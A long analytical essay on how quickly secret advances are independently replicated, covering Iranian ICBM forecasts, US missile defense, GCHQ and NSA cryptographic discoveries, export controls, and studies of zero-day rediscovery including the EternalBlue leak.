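Forecasts about Iranian ICBMs still depend on a decision Tehran may never make. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (May 2025) listed none at present and 60 in 2035. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the agency's condition that Tehran would have to decide to pursue them, but also reported that Iran "will field 60" by then. In the latest official statement, Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told the Senate in March that Iran had shown technology it could use "to begin to develop a militarily viable ICBM before 2035," if it tried. This statement is vaguer and cannot be scored, because it gives no date by which Iran would have a working missile. Gabbard added that the agencies would revise the assessment once they knew how much damage American strikes had done to Iran's missile factories.

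### Engines, tests and warheads

Long range is hard to achieve for a mathematical reason, which the 1995 analysts set out in an annex. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed that one stage of a rocket gains is

velocity gain = specific impulse × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the speed a rocket stage gains equals its specific impulse, the push from each kilogram of propellant, times the natural logarithm of its full weight divided by its empty weight. A hypothetical rocket with a specific impulse of 2,500 newton-seconds per kilogram that weighs 10 tons full and 2 tons empty gains about 4,000 meters per second. Doubling the propellant from 8 to 16 tons raises this only to about 5,500 meters per second, even if the bigger tanks add no weight. A warhead needs roughly 7,000 meters per second to travel 10,000 kilometers. Engineers therefore need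 better propellants, lighter structures, and several stages that separate and ignite in flight.

Most of the 1995 analysts considered propulsion the greatest obstacle. The theory was widely available, but few countries had the materials, factories and test equipment, and the companies that made ICBM engines kept the important details to themselves. A minority thought guidance would be harder. A country might need ten years or more to develop its own guidance system for long-range missiles, but the analysts expected that a determined buyer could get one abroad within five.

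Foreign help sped up the early stages. Most new missile states began with the Soviet Scud, which came from the German V-2. North Korea scaled up the Scud's engine for the No Dong, and Iran's Shahab-3 derives from the No Dong. The commissioners wrote that Russian assistance had "greatly accelerated" Iran's missile program, and mentioned reports that Iran had acquired engines or designs from the SS-4, an old Soviet medium-range missile. But Iran had much of this help by 1998 and still has no ICBM, so foreign help seems to have been more useful for building medium-range missiles than ICBMs.

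Export controls and sanctions slowed other programs. The 1995 analysts credited the control regime with helping to end missile programs in Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and with delaying those of India, Pakistan and Libya. Muammar Qadhafi had once spoken of wanting an ICBM "to attack New York," but after years of foreign assistance, Libya had unguided rockets that could fly about 200 kilometers. The commission's ten-year forecast for Iraq assumed that the United Nations would first lift its controls. The analysts acknowledged that the regime could not stop engineers from carrying knowledge abroad or companies from selling small parts and equipment with civilian uses.

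Limits on testing also held North Korea back. The 1995 analysts noted that it could not test a long-range missile without flying over a neighbor, and for some years around 2001 it observed a moratorium on long-range flights. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* argued that new missile states needed few tests, since Pakistan had responded to an Indian missile test within days by launching two missiles it had never tested. But those missiles used proven Chinese and North Korean technology, and a country building its first ICBM usually can't buy a proven one. The 1995 analysts did not expect any country with ICBMs to sell them.

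The warhead also has to survive the heat and vibration of re-entry. The 1995 analysts thought a country that had solved the other problems could easily make a crude, blunt re-entry vehicle, and that North Korea would need no more than five years. Thielmann considered re-entry a serious engineering problem for a country with no long-distance test range. A first nuclear weapon also tends to be heavy, and extra weight shortens a missile's range. In 1999 the agencies warned that North Korea could turn its satellite launcher into a missile that reached the United States with a light payload. That payload, which critics called the "golf ball of death", was too small to be nuclear.

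In Iran's case, politics may have mattered as much as engineering. For years it kept to a declared limit of 2,000 kilometers on the range of its missiles. On November 7, 2026, the Associated Press reported that the Revolutionary Guard had dropped the limit, and that Iran was not known to have missiles that could exceed it (ABC News, *Iran says it has lifted its self-imposed limit on missile ranges*). However, the Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had fired two missiles in March toward Diego Garcia, an island base about 4,000 kilometers away (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*). The launches don't prove that the missiles could reach the base, but Iran may already have had missiles that could exceed the old limit. Iranian members of parliament are now asking for an order to build an ICBM. If the supreme leader gives it publicly, the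 commission's forecast for Iran will have a clear starting date for the first time.

### Interceptors before the threat

The United States acted on the shorter forecast. It had already set up an office in 1997 to develop a national missile defense. The commission's 1998 report then prompted Congress to pass a law in 1999 committing the country to deploy a defense as soon as the technology allowed, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union barred such a defense, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it. The first five interceptors were in place in Alaska in 2004.

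Each interceptor is a three-stage rocket that releases a "kill vehicle" above the atmosphere. Radars and other sensors direct the vehicle toward the incoming warhead, and it then steers itself into the warhead. The system is meant to protect all fifty states against a small attack. The Bush administration planned 44 interceptors. The Obama administration cut the number to 30, then restored the original plan in 2013. The 44th interceptor went into its silo in November 2017, the year North Korea tested ICBMs.

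The United States therefore had a defense in place when the threat arrived, but not a very good one. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, test-range data guided the interceptor close to its target. The system's first hit on an ICBM-class target, described in Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*, came years after the interceptors entered service. Sankaran and Fetter still call the system "limited and unproven". They think its most serious weakness is that the Missile Defense Agency has not shown that the system can cope with simple countermeasures, which would cost North Korea very little compared with the missiles.

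The American Physical Society (2022) judged that American defenses against North Korean ICBMs were poor and would probably remain so for fifteen years. The Missile Defense Agency rejected this, pointing to recent successful tests and a favorable report from the Pentagon's testing office (Breaking Defense, *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats*, 2022). Successful tests show that the interceptors can hit a target, but not whether the system would work against an enemy who used decoys. Lamb, Grego and colleagues examined the problem again for the society in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). They considered attacks by one North Korean missile and by ten in quick succession, according to *Strategic Missile Defence*, VCDNP's report on a seminar about the study.

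Rushing the work also raised its cost, because the agency was building interceptors while still proving their design. After a design problem appeared in a new interceptor already in production, the cost of confirming that the interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to a GAO finding reported by Defense Daily. The agency then tried to replace the kill vehicle but gave up after the cost had more than tripled. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that experts had repeatedly warned the agency about technical problems.

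Estimates of total spending usually include other missile defenses, so they don't show what these interceptors alone cost. The Heritage Foundation (2024), which favors stronger defenses, put American missile defense spending at more than $170 billion over two decades and described homeland protection as "largely unchanged from 2004". Its analysts wanted the government to do more, while the physicists doubted that the system would work, but both thought the country had little protection for its money.

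Lockheed Martin is developing a replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, under a contract worth about $18 billion that covers 20 interceptors. Defense One (2026) reported in August that it was eighteen months behind schedule but that the company still promised to field it by 2030.

Even if the interceptors were reliable, there would soon be too few of them. If operators fired four at each incoming missile, the present 44 could engage eleven missiles. The 20 new ones would raise the total to 64 if the old ones all stayed in service, enough for sixteen missiles. The Defense Intelligence Agency says North Korea has ten or fewer ICBMs but expects it to have 50 by 2035, which would require 200 interceptors. North Korea is also trying to improve its missiles. Lieutenant General Adams told Congress in 2026 that a new solid-fuel ICBM it had displayed in October was probably meant to challenge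 American defenses.

Because the United States deployed early, North Korea's first few ICBMs faced a defense that might have stopped one of them. Without the alarm of 1998, the United States might have had no interceptors ready in 2017. But if it had planned around the 1995 forecast, it could have spent more than a decade on testing before installing the first interceptor. Much of the early money paid for hardware that the agency then had to fix or replace. In 2003 Thielmann complained that the money was also being spent on the wrong threat, because the missiles North Korea and Iran had could reach American troops and allies but not American cities.

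## Secret advances in cryptography

A new way to make or break codes requires little more than an idea, some mathematics and a computer, unlike a long-range missile, which requires engines, factories and test flights. Cryptography therefore comes close to showing how long a secret lasts when knowledge is the only barrier. From 1970 on, cryptographers working in secret for the British and American governments and for IBM made several discoveries that university researchers made independently about two to sixteen years later. No dated forecast of any of these rediscoveries is known, so the lags can be measured but error ratios cannot be calculated. The closest thing to a forecast is the American policy of the 1990s on exporting encryption, which was based on the assumption that foreigners would stay behind.

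### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the setting that locks and unlocks a message. Armies had to make, deliver and guard these keys. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) recounts that British officers expected cheap radios to put every soldier in constant contact with a commander, and could not see how to supply all the keys. At the beginning of 1969 they took the problem to James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, the British agency that makes and breaks codes.

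Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a key in advance. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares it to a padlock. Bob sends copies of his open padlock to every post office but keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with one of Bob's padlocks, so only Bob can open it.

The best-known mathematical padlock is RSA, named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. In a toy example, Bob picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send Bob the number 4, Alice raises it to the third power, divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder:

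4³ = 64, which leaves 31

Bob raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33 again, which leaves a remainder of 4. The exponent 7 is his private key. He used the primes 3 and 11 to find a number that, when multiplied by the public exponent 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone can split 33 into its two primes and do the same, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to split.

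A related method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, lets two people create a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. Both start from public numbers, say 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 5 and sends the remainder of 3⁵ divided by 17, which is 5. Bob secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷ divided by 17, which is 11. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by 17, and both get a remainder of 10. They can use that number as the key to an ordinary cipher.

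### Three discoveries at GCHQ

Ellis at first saw no reason to look for a way to encrypt messages without a shared secret key, because everyone thought it was impossible for a receiver to read a message that an eavesdropper with the same information couldn't. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, he describes a 1944 Bell Telephone report as the turning point. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would need no key. Ellis realized that the receiver could take part in the encryption, and one night in bed he proved in a few minutes that this could work for ordinary messages too.

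His proof used three lookup tables too large for anyone to build, so it showed that a solution existed without supplying a practical one. GCHQ's mathematicians then searched for a practical version for more than three years. Clifford Cocks, a number theorist from Cambridge, joined the agency in September 1973. About six weeks later a colleague mentioned the problem to him, and he solved it in half an hour. His method differed from RSA only in using the product of the primes as the public exponent.

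Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, didn't believe it. He spent an evening trying to find the flaw and came up with another method instead. He described one version in January 1974 and later simplified it into what is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but he didn't write up the simpler version until August 1976.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In the open | Lag |
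|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | January 1970 | June 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | By 1975, written up August 1976 | November 1976 | About 2 years, or 3 months from the write-up |

Neither Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford nor the RSA group at MIT had any help from GCHQ. Diffie heard a rumor of the British work years later and visited Ellis in September 1982, but Ellis would admit only that "you people did much more with it than we did." GCHQ made the story public in December 1997. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) dates Cocks's first public lecture on it to December 18, less than a month after Ellis died. The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported the release of scans of two of Ellis's 1970 papers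 in March 2016.

The lag for the basic idea could be longer. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), claimed the agency had public-key methods before GCHQ did. Internal NSA accounts credit the British with the idea, so the claim is doubtful.

### What GCHQ did with its lead

Ellis mentions no forecast of when outsiders might find the method. Williamson came closest to noticing that they were nearing it. He ended his August 1976 paper, *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, by pointing to published research on how many steps a computer needs to calculate a function. He thought this research was directly relevant and regretted that he lacked the background to follow it. Diffie and Hellman had published their idea two months earlier.

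GCHQ hardly used its lead. Singh says this was because computers of the early 1970s were too slow, but Williamson's figures make that less convincing. He estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key, and that special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph. These speeds are too slow for encrypting conversations, but two stations that need a new key once a day can wait five minutes. Williamson concluded that GCHQ could build the system with the technology of the time.

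Doubt about the mathematics probably mattered more. Williamson said he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that the method was secure, though he admitted that ordinary ciphers had no such proof either. The NSA, which had been studying the British idea, also worried that someone might find a fast way to factor large numbers. Both agencies disliked that anyone could encrypt a message with the recipient's public key and pretend to be someone else. By December 1977 GCHQ was considering applications, but many people there feared that such impostors would make the system unusable.

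RSA can also show who sent a message, through the digital signatures that Diffie and Hellman proposed in 1976. Bob can sign the number 4 by raising it to the seventh power, where 7 is his private key, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, but only someone with the private key could have produced the 16. Schneier (1998) points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had not seen this use. If more people had read GCHQ's work, someone might have found it sooner.

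Secrecy also kept GCHQ from getting credit for the method or making money from it. Its managers had ruled out a patent because an application would reveal the method and because they weren't sure that anyone could patent mathematics. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one in 1976, Williamson wanted to go public to block them, but his superiors refused. The company that sold RSA products fetched $200 million in 1996. GCHQ considered disclosing the method in 1984, when it was already in textbooks and secrecy no longer kept it from rivals, but dropped the plan after a retired intelligence officer's memoirs embarrassed the government.

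### A secret attack and the Data Encryption Standard

IBM and the NSA made better use of a different secret. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages sent by its cash machines. IBM's cipher became the basis of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the NSA helped design and the US government adopted in 1977.

DES scrambles each 64-bit block of a message in sixteen rounds, using a 56-bit key. In each round, it combines message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. It then passes the results through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four.

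An attacker who tries to follow one message through the cipher gets lost at once, because the unknown key changes the input to every table. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. If *a* and *b* are the message bits and *k* is the key, then

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into the S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are more likely than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, only eight of the sixteen possible output differences ever occur, and one of them occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. The attacker chains the most likely differences through the rounds, gets a huge number of message pairs encrypted, and looks for a pair whose final difference fits the prediction. Such a pair reveals some bits of the key.

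The IBM team knew this method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". One of its members, Coppersmith, described the defenses twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The designers chose the tables so that no output difference would occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, which limits the attacker's chance of guessing right at each table to one in four. They also wired the rounds together so that a difference would have to pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about nineteen over the twelve rounds that an attacker has to predict. If the tables behave independently, the chance of guessing right at all of them is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion.

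University researchers found the method in stages. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began work that year in Israel, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without revealing how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, again in an attack on FEAL. That July, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) reported an attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. The method was faster than trying every key for versions with up to fifteen rounds, but not for the full cipher, which has sixteen.

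Biham and Shamir later found an attack on all sixteen rounds. It needs about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine. A machine that encrypted one megabyte a second would take forty years to encrypt them. Coppersmith helped design DES and had an interest in defending it, but Biham and Shamir's first attack failed at the sixteenth round, which supports his account. IBM's defenses were sound, and they protected the public against a method that no one would publish for another sixteen years.

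IBM did not publish its design rules because they would have revealed the attack. After discussions with the NSA, the company decided that disclosure would reduce the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. FEAL illustrates that advantage, since its designers evidently didn't know what IBM knew. IBM's silence also made people suspect that the NSA had built a trap door into DES. A Senate committee cleared the agency in 1977, but many academics remained unconvinced.

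They had some reason to be suspicious. The NSA's internal history shows that the agency strengthened the tables against every attack except trying all the keys, and then pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two compromised on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so DES ended up with 1/256 as many keys as IBM had planned and 256 times as many as the NSA wanted. In 1979 Inman publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false", which Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) describes as misleading at best.

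Critics argued in 1976 that someone could break DES by brute force for about $9 million. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped ensure that the short key was the cipher's weak point, so it already knew of the weakness.

### The unexplained correction to SHA

In 1993 the US government published the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the NSA had designed. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 160 bits long in this case. People who sign a document digitally usually sign its fingerprint, so a forger who can make two documents with the same fingerprint can get a signature on one and attach it to the other. Finding such a pair by trial and error should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

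In 1995 the government replaced the standard after the NSA found a weakness. The NSA did not describe the weakness, but the change was public and small. SHA cuts each block of a file into sixteen 32-bit words and expands them to eighty by XORing earlier words together. The corrected version also rotates the bits of each new word by one place. Without that rotation, bits in different positions never mix during the expansion, so an attacker can alter one position and know that the change will stay there.

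Two French cryptographers, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux, published an attack in August 1998 that exploited this. It needed about 2⁶¹ steps, some 500,000 times fewer than trial and error, and it failed against the corrected version. The NSA has not confirmed that it had found the same attack, but the rotation blocks this one so precisely that the agency was very likely worried about it.

The public attack came a little over three years after the correction, even though the correction showed outsiders exactly where to look and they could draw on eight years of published work on differential attacks. The lag from the NSA's own discovery is longer by an unknown amount. The NSA used its lead almost entirely for defense, repairing the standard before anyone outside could exploit the flaw.

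### Export controls as a forecast

The NSA tried to contain public-key cryptography after its publication. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee acting as a private citizen, wrote to the engineers' institute that had published Hellman's work, warning that such papers might break arms export laws. Hellman took legal advice and presented his group's new results anyway. Inman, who became NSA director that month, had a bill drafted that would have let a board restrict sensitive research for up to five years, with prison for violators. The bill made no progress in Congress. He settled for a voluntary review of papers before publication, which lasted about a decade and changed very little.

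Inman feared that foreign governments would adopt the new methods and that the NSA would no longer be able to read their messages. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that this happened much more slowly than he had expected, because "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments. The agency gave no warning that the secret methods would become public, and then overestimated how quickly people would use them. Similarly, the Soviet Union had built its first atomic bomb earlier than forecast, but its arsenal then grew more slowly than forecast.

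Demand for encryption arrived with the internet. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and from 1992 companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A DES key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key. Officials argued that American programs ran on most of the world's computers, so if strong encryption came built in, foreign governments, terrorists and criminals would use it without trying. They argued that keeping it out of exported software would preserve the NSA's access for some years longer. They were assuming that foreign companies could not, or would not, supply the same thing. Officials gave no date by which foreigners would catch up, so we can't calculate an error ratio for the forecast, but we can check the assumption.

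The forecast was wrong about cipher design from the start. In 1991 Xuejia Lai and James Massey in Zurich had published IDEA, a cipher with a 128-bit key. DES was by then the most widely used encryption method in the world, despite export restrictions. The NSA's history cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products developed and distributed in 33 countries, but doesn't separate American products from foreign ones.

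In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published a study of the question. Thirteen of its sixteen members had received classified briefings, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the secret material. The committee thought that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended relaxing the controls in steps without abolishing them, and letting companies export DES freely. This proposal was cautious, and it looked even more so two years later because of the $250,000 machine.

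In June 1999, researchers led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong ciphers such as IDEA or triple DES, which applies DES three times. The count doesn't show how good the products were or how many people used them, but a foreign government that wanted strong encryption didn't need to wait for an American export license. In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single review, except to a few embargoed countries. That October it chose a Belgian design, Rijndael, to replace DES as its own standard.

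Supporters of the controls could fairly reply that the aim had always been to limit what foreigners used, not what they could design. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s the international versions of American browsers came with 40-bit keys. The controls probably did delay ordinary foreigners' use of strong encryption by several years. They also left those users poorly protected. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using the university's idle computers. In 2015, researchers found they could still trick many websites into using leftover export-grade keys. The government used much of the delay to promote systems that would give officials a spare key, but buyers didn't want them.

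### Why two years or sixteen

The clearest evidence that the number of researchers matters is how long each community took to find a working method. GCHQ took 46 months from Ellis's proof, while outsiders took ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. GCHQ had able mathematicians, but only a few of them could hear about the problem, and the new number theorist who solved it learned of it in a chance conversation. Diffie and Hellman put the same problem in front of everyone who read the journals. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Outsiders also explored directions that GCHQ hadn't. Ellis acknowledged that nobody in the closed community had anticipated the "knapsack" ciphers that Hellman and Ralph Merkle published, although these turned out to be weak.

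People also have to believe there is something to find. Ellis wrote that before 1969 there had been "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible", and the belief that it was impossible also held back outsiders until Diffie and Hellman challenged it. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret longest partly because IBM and the NSA gave no sign that it existed. After Shamir showed in 1989 that he could break a shortened DES, Murphy published the method within about a year, though he was building on den Boer's work and may not have needed the encouragement.

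The DES tables were public from 1977, and suspicious academics examined them closely for thirteen years. They even worked out several of IBM's design rules from the tables alone. But they were looking for a hidden weakness, and missed that the tables were designed to resist differential cryptanalysis. That technique may also be harder to discover than RSA, and there are too few cases to separate the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of how many people worked on it.

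Practical need also draws people into cryptography. Hellman told Inman that computers and communications were merging and that businesses would need encryption the government wasn't going to provide. Inman found that the NSA had not yet noticed this problem. An agency trying to forecast rediscovery could have learned more from that trend than from the mathematics.

The NSA would have learned little from individual research plans. It reviewed Ronald Rivest's application for the government grant that later helped pay for RSA, and returned it without comment. The agency's historians complained that the wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". But Rivest applied before he and his colleagues had the method, so the application may not have contained any sign of it.

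## Software flaws that governments kept secret

The secret discoveries in cryptography show how long a secret can last, but there were too few to measure how often someone else finds one. Software flaws number in the thousands, so researchers can measure that rate. An undisclosed flaw, or zero-day, is one that its finder knows about but the software's maker does not. In 2017 two research teams estimated how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, which is called rediscovery, and their headline figures were far apart.

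### "Nobody but us"

An agency that knows of an undisclosed flaw can break into computers whose owners have installed every available update. If it tells the software's maker, the maker issues a repair, called a patch, and the agency gradually loses its access. But offices, hospitals and ministries in the agency's own country often run the same software as its targets. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, they stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

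Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, explains that when the NSA finds a flaw, it tries to judge whether anyone else could find it too. If it thinks nobody will, it may keep the flaw secret. This judgment, known as NOBUS ("nobody but us"), is a forecast about independent replication, usually without a date. The NSA doesn't publish its judgments about particular flaws, so outsiders can't calculate error ratios for them, but they can test the NOBUS assumption on large groups of flaws.

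### RAND's two hundred exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to get into a computer or take control of it. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation obtained records of 207 exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. The records came from a private group that builds exploits, some of whose researchers had worked for governments. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. BUSBY held back another 20 or 30 exploits as too sensitive. Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone had since published or patched the flaws used by the 207 exploits.

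The study had good enough dates to estimate how long the flaws behind 127 exploits stayed secret. A quarter lasted less than about eighteen months, half lasted about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average of 6.9 years comes from a statistical model, because many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended.

Their other headline figure is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of flaws each year. To get it, they took stock once a year, removed the exploits whose flaws had come out, and used the median yearly loss. If every flaw faced that risk every year, the chance of keeping one exclusive would be

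chance still exclusive after *n* years = (1 − yearly rate)ⁿ

which gives 0.943⁵, or about 75 percent after five years.

The rate of 5.7 percent a year is too optimistic for a newly found flaw. It implies that the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years, not 6.9. The rate is low because it covers the whole stock, including flaws in abandoned software, flaws whose status the researchers couldn't establish, and old flaws that had already survived their riskiest period. Ablon and Bogart's table of survival by age shows that outsiders found 21 percent of the flaws within a year of BUSBY's discovery and 50 percent within five. The sample is small, so the first-year figure could plausibly be from 15 to 29 percent. An agency deciding whether to keep a new flaw should still use this table, which gives "nobody but us" an even chance of holding for five years.

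### Thousands of bug reports

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 mostly serious flaws from public bug reports and records from Google. The flaws were in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the public learned of it, usually through a patch. By this measure, 12.7 percent of all the flaws were rediscovered, compared with 10.8 percent of those in Chrome and 21.9 percent of those in Android.

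These figures revise the first version of the study, from July 2017, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 percent, as Naked Security reported. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier admitted that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's testing system or repeat reports from the same person. They also withdrew a calculation of how many of the NSA's flaws others would find, because nobody outside the agency knows what kinds of flaws it keeps.

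| Source of the rate | Found by others within a year | Still exclusive after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly loss from the stock | 5.7% | 75% |
| Ablon and Bogart, survival by age | 21% | 50% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, all software | 12.7% | 51% |
| Herr and colleagues, revised, Android | 21.9% | 29% |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15–20% | 33–44% |

Only the 50 percent in the second row comes from following flaws for years. The other five-year figures assume that the yearly rate never changes, which is doubtful for the bug reports. More than 60 percent of the duplicates for Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first report, and the count stopped once a patch came out. An agency's secret flaw has no patch, so more people might eventually find it. On the other hand, researchers follow one another to promising parts of a program, which probably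 inflates the early duplicates, and they can't follow an agency that keeps its findings secret.

The two teams also studied different flaws. BUSBY developed exploits good enough to sell to governments, and about 60 percent of them were for software whose code outsiders can't read, mostly from Microsoft. Herr and colleagues studied open-source code, which anyone could search, often with the same automated tools, and some of the bugs in their sample may be useless to an attacker. The RAND data better show what an intelligence agency's stock of flaws is like, while the bug reports better show what happens when many people search popular software at once. Herr and colleagues thought RAND's 5.7 percent was too low, and RAND's own survival table supports them for new flaws.

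Neither team could count rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet, so both may have underestimated how often flaws are rediscovered. Public records also miss some rediscoveries. Two parties found Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that had been in the code for years, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Logan Brown, whose company sells undisclosed flaws, told Motherboard that they lasted about a year on average and three at most, much less than RAND found (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). Both studies also predate the AI models whose duplicate findings became a practical concern in 2026.

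"Nobody but us" can be a reasonable judgment about each flaw an agency holds and still be wrong about the collection every year, because even a low rate of rediscovery adds up across many flaws. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated with "moderate confidence" that the NSA held only dozens of flaws, according to Fortune (2016). If an agency holds 50 flaws and each has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered in a year, it should expect others to find about three of them that year, and the chance that they find at least one is about 95 percent.

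### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA lost control of EternalBlue, its exploit for Microsoft Windows, through a leak. Neither study's rediscovery rate covers leaks.

The first known loss came in March 2016, when Buckeye, a Chinese espionage group, began using its own version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer. The security company Symantec described this three years later in *Buckeye*. The group's attacks also relied on two Windows flaws. Microsoft did not know about one until Symantec reported it, and Security Affairs identifies the other as one that the Equation Group exploits EternalRomance and EternalSynergy also used. Nobody has shown that Buckeye had EternalBlue.

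Symantec thought Buckeye might have captured the code when the NSA attacked Buckeye's computers, and then built its own version. The Hacker News (2019) also gives two explanations for which Symantec saw less evidence, a poorly secured NSA server and a leak by an insider. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, said only that it was unknown how Buckeye got the code. If Symantec's explanation is right, this was aided replication, like the German copy of the magnetron. But an agency may never learn that a target has kept a copy of its exploit, whereas Britain could see that a bomber had failed to return.

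In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Healey, 2016) reports that the first release contained fifteen exploits. Several appeared to use undisclosed flaws in security products from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet, which protected many American companies. The NSA had left those companies exposed to keep its access to others' systems.

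In March 2017 Microsoft patched the flaws that EternalBlue, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy used. The Shadow Brokers didn't publish these exploits until April 14, which suggests that someone who already knew about them, most likely the NSA, had warned Microsoft.

In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. The patch was about two months old, but machines whose owners had not installed it were still vulnerable. The later NotPetya attack also used leaked NSA tools. Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

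Two months is a short time for every organization to update its computers. Some can't update without stopping work, and some industrial equipment depends on old software. Ablon and Bogart cite a finding that Conficker, an earlier worm, still infected nearly a million machines six years after a patch was available. Attackers can move much faster. BUSBY needed a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and the makers of WannaCry could skip that step because the Shadow Brokers had already published a working exploit.

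If there was a warning in 2017, it gave careful users a chance to protect themselves. An earlier warning would have given slower users more time and cut short Buckeye's use of the flaw, which the NSA also had. But the NSA may not have known about Buckeye, since Symantec published its evidence only in 2019. The agency's case for secrecy relied partly on its belief that it would notice if someone else had the same flaw.

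### Deciding what to disclose

American agencies decide together whether to report a software flaw to the software's maker, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In 2014, after Heartbleed, White House cybersecurity coordinator Michael Daniel published the questions that officials should ask. They cover how widely Americans use the software, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were using it. They also cover how badly the government needs the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. Officials should also estimate how likely someone else is to find the flaw, which is a forecast of replication.

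In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the software flaws that went through its internal review, in products made or used in the United States. According to Lincoln Daily News, a former White House official said the agency had probably used many of them before disclosing them. The percentage doesn't show how long the NSA kept those flaws secret or how valuable the rest were. An agency could reach that percentage by disclosing flaws it had no use for.

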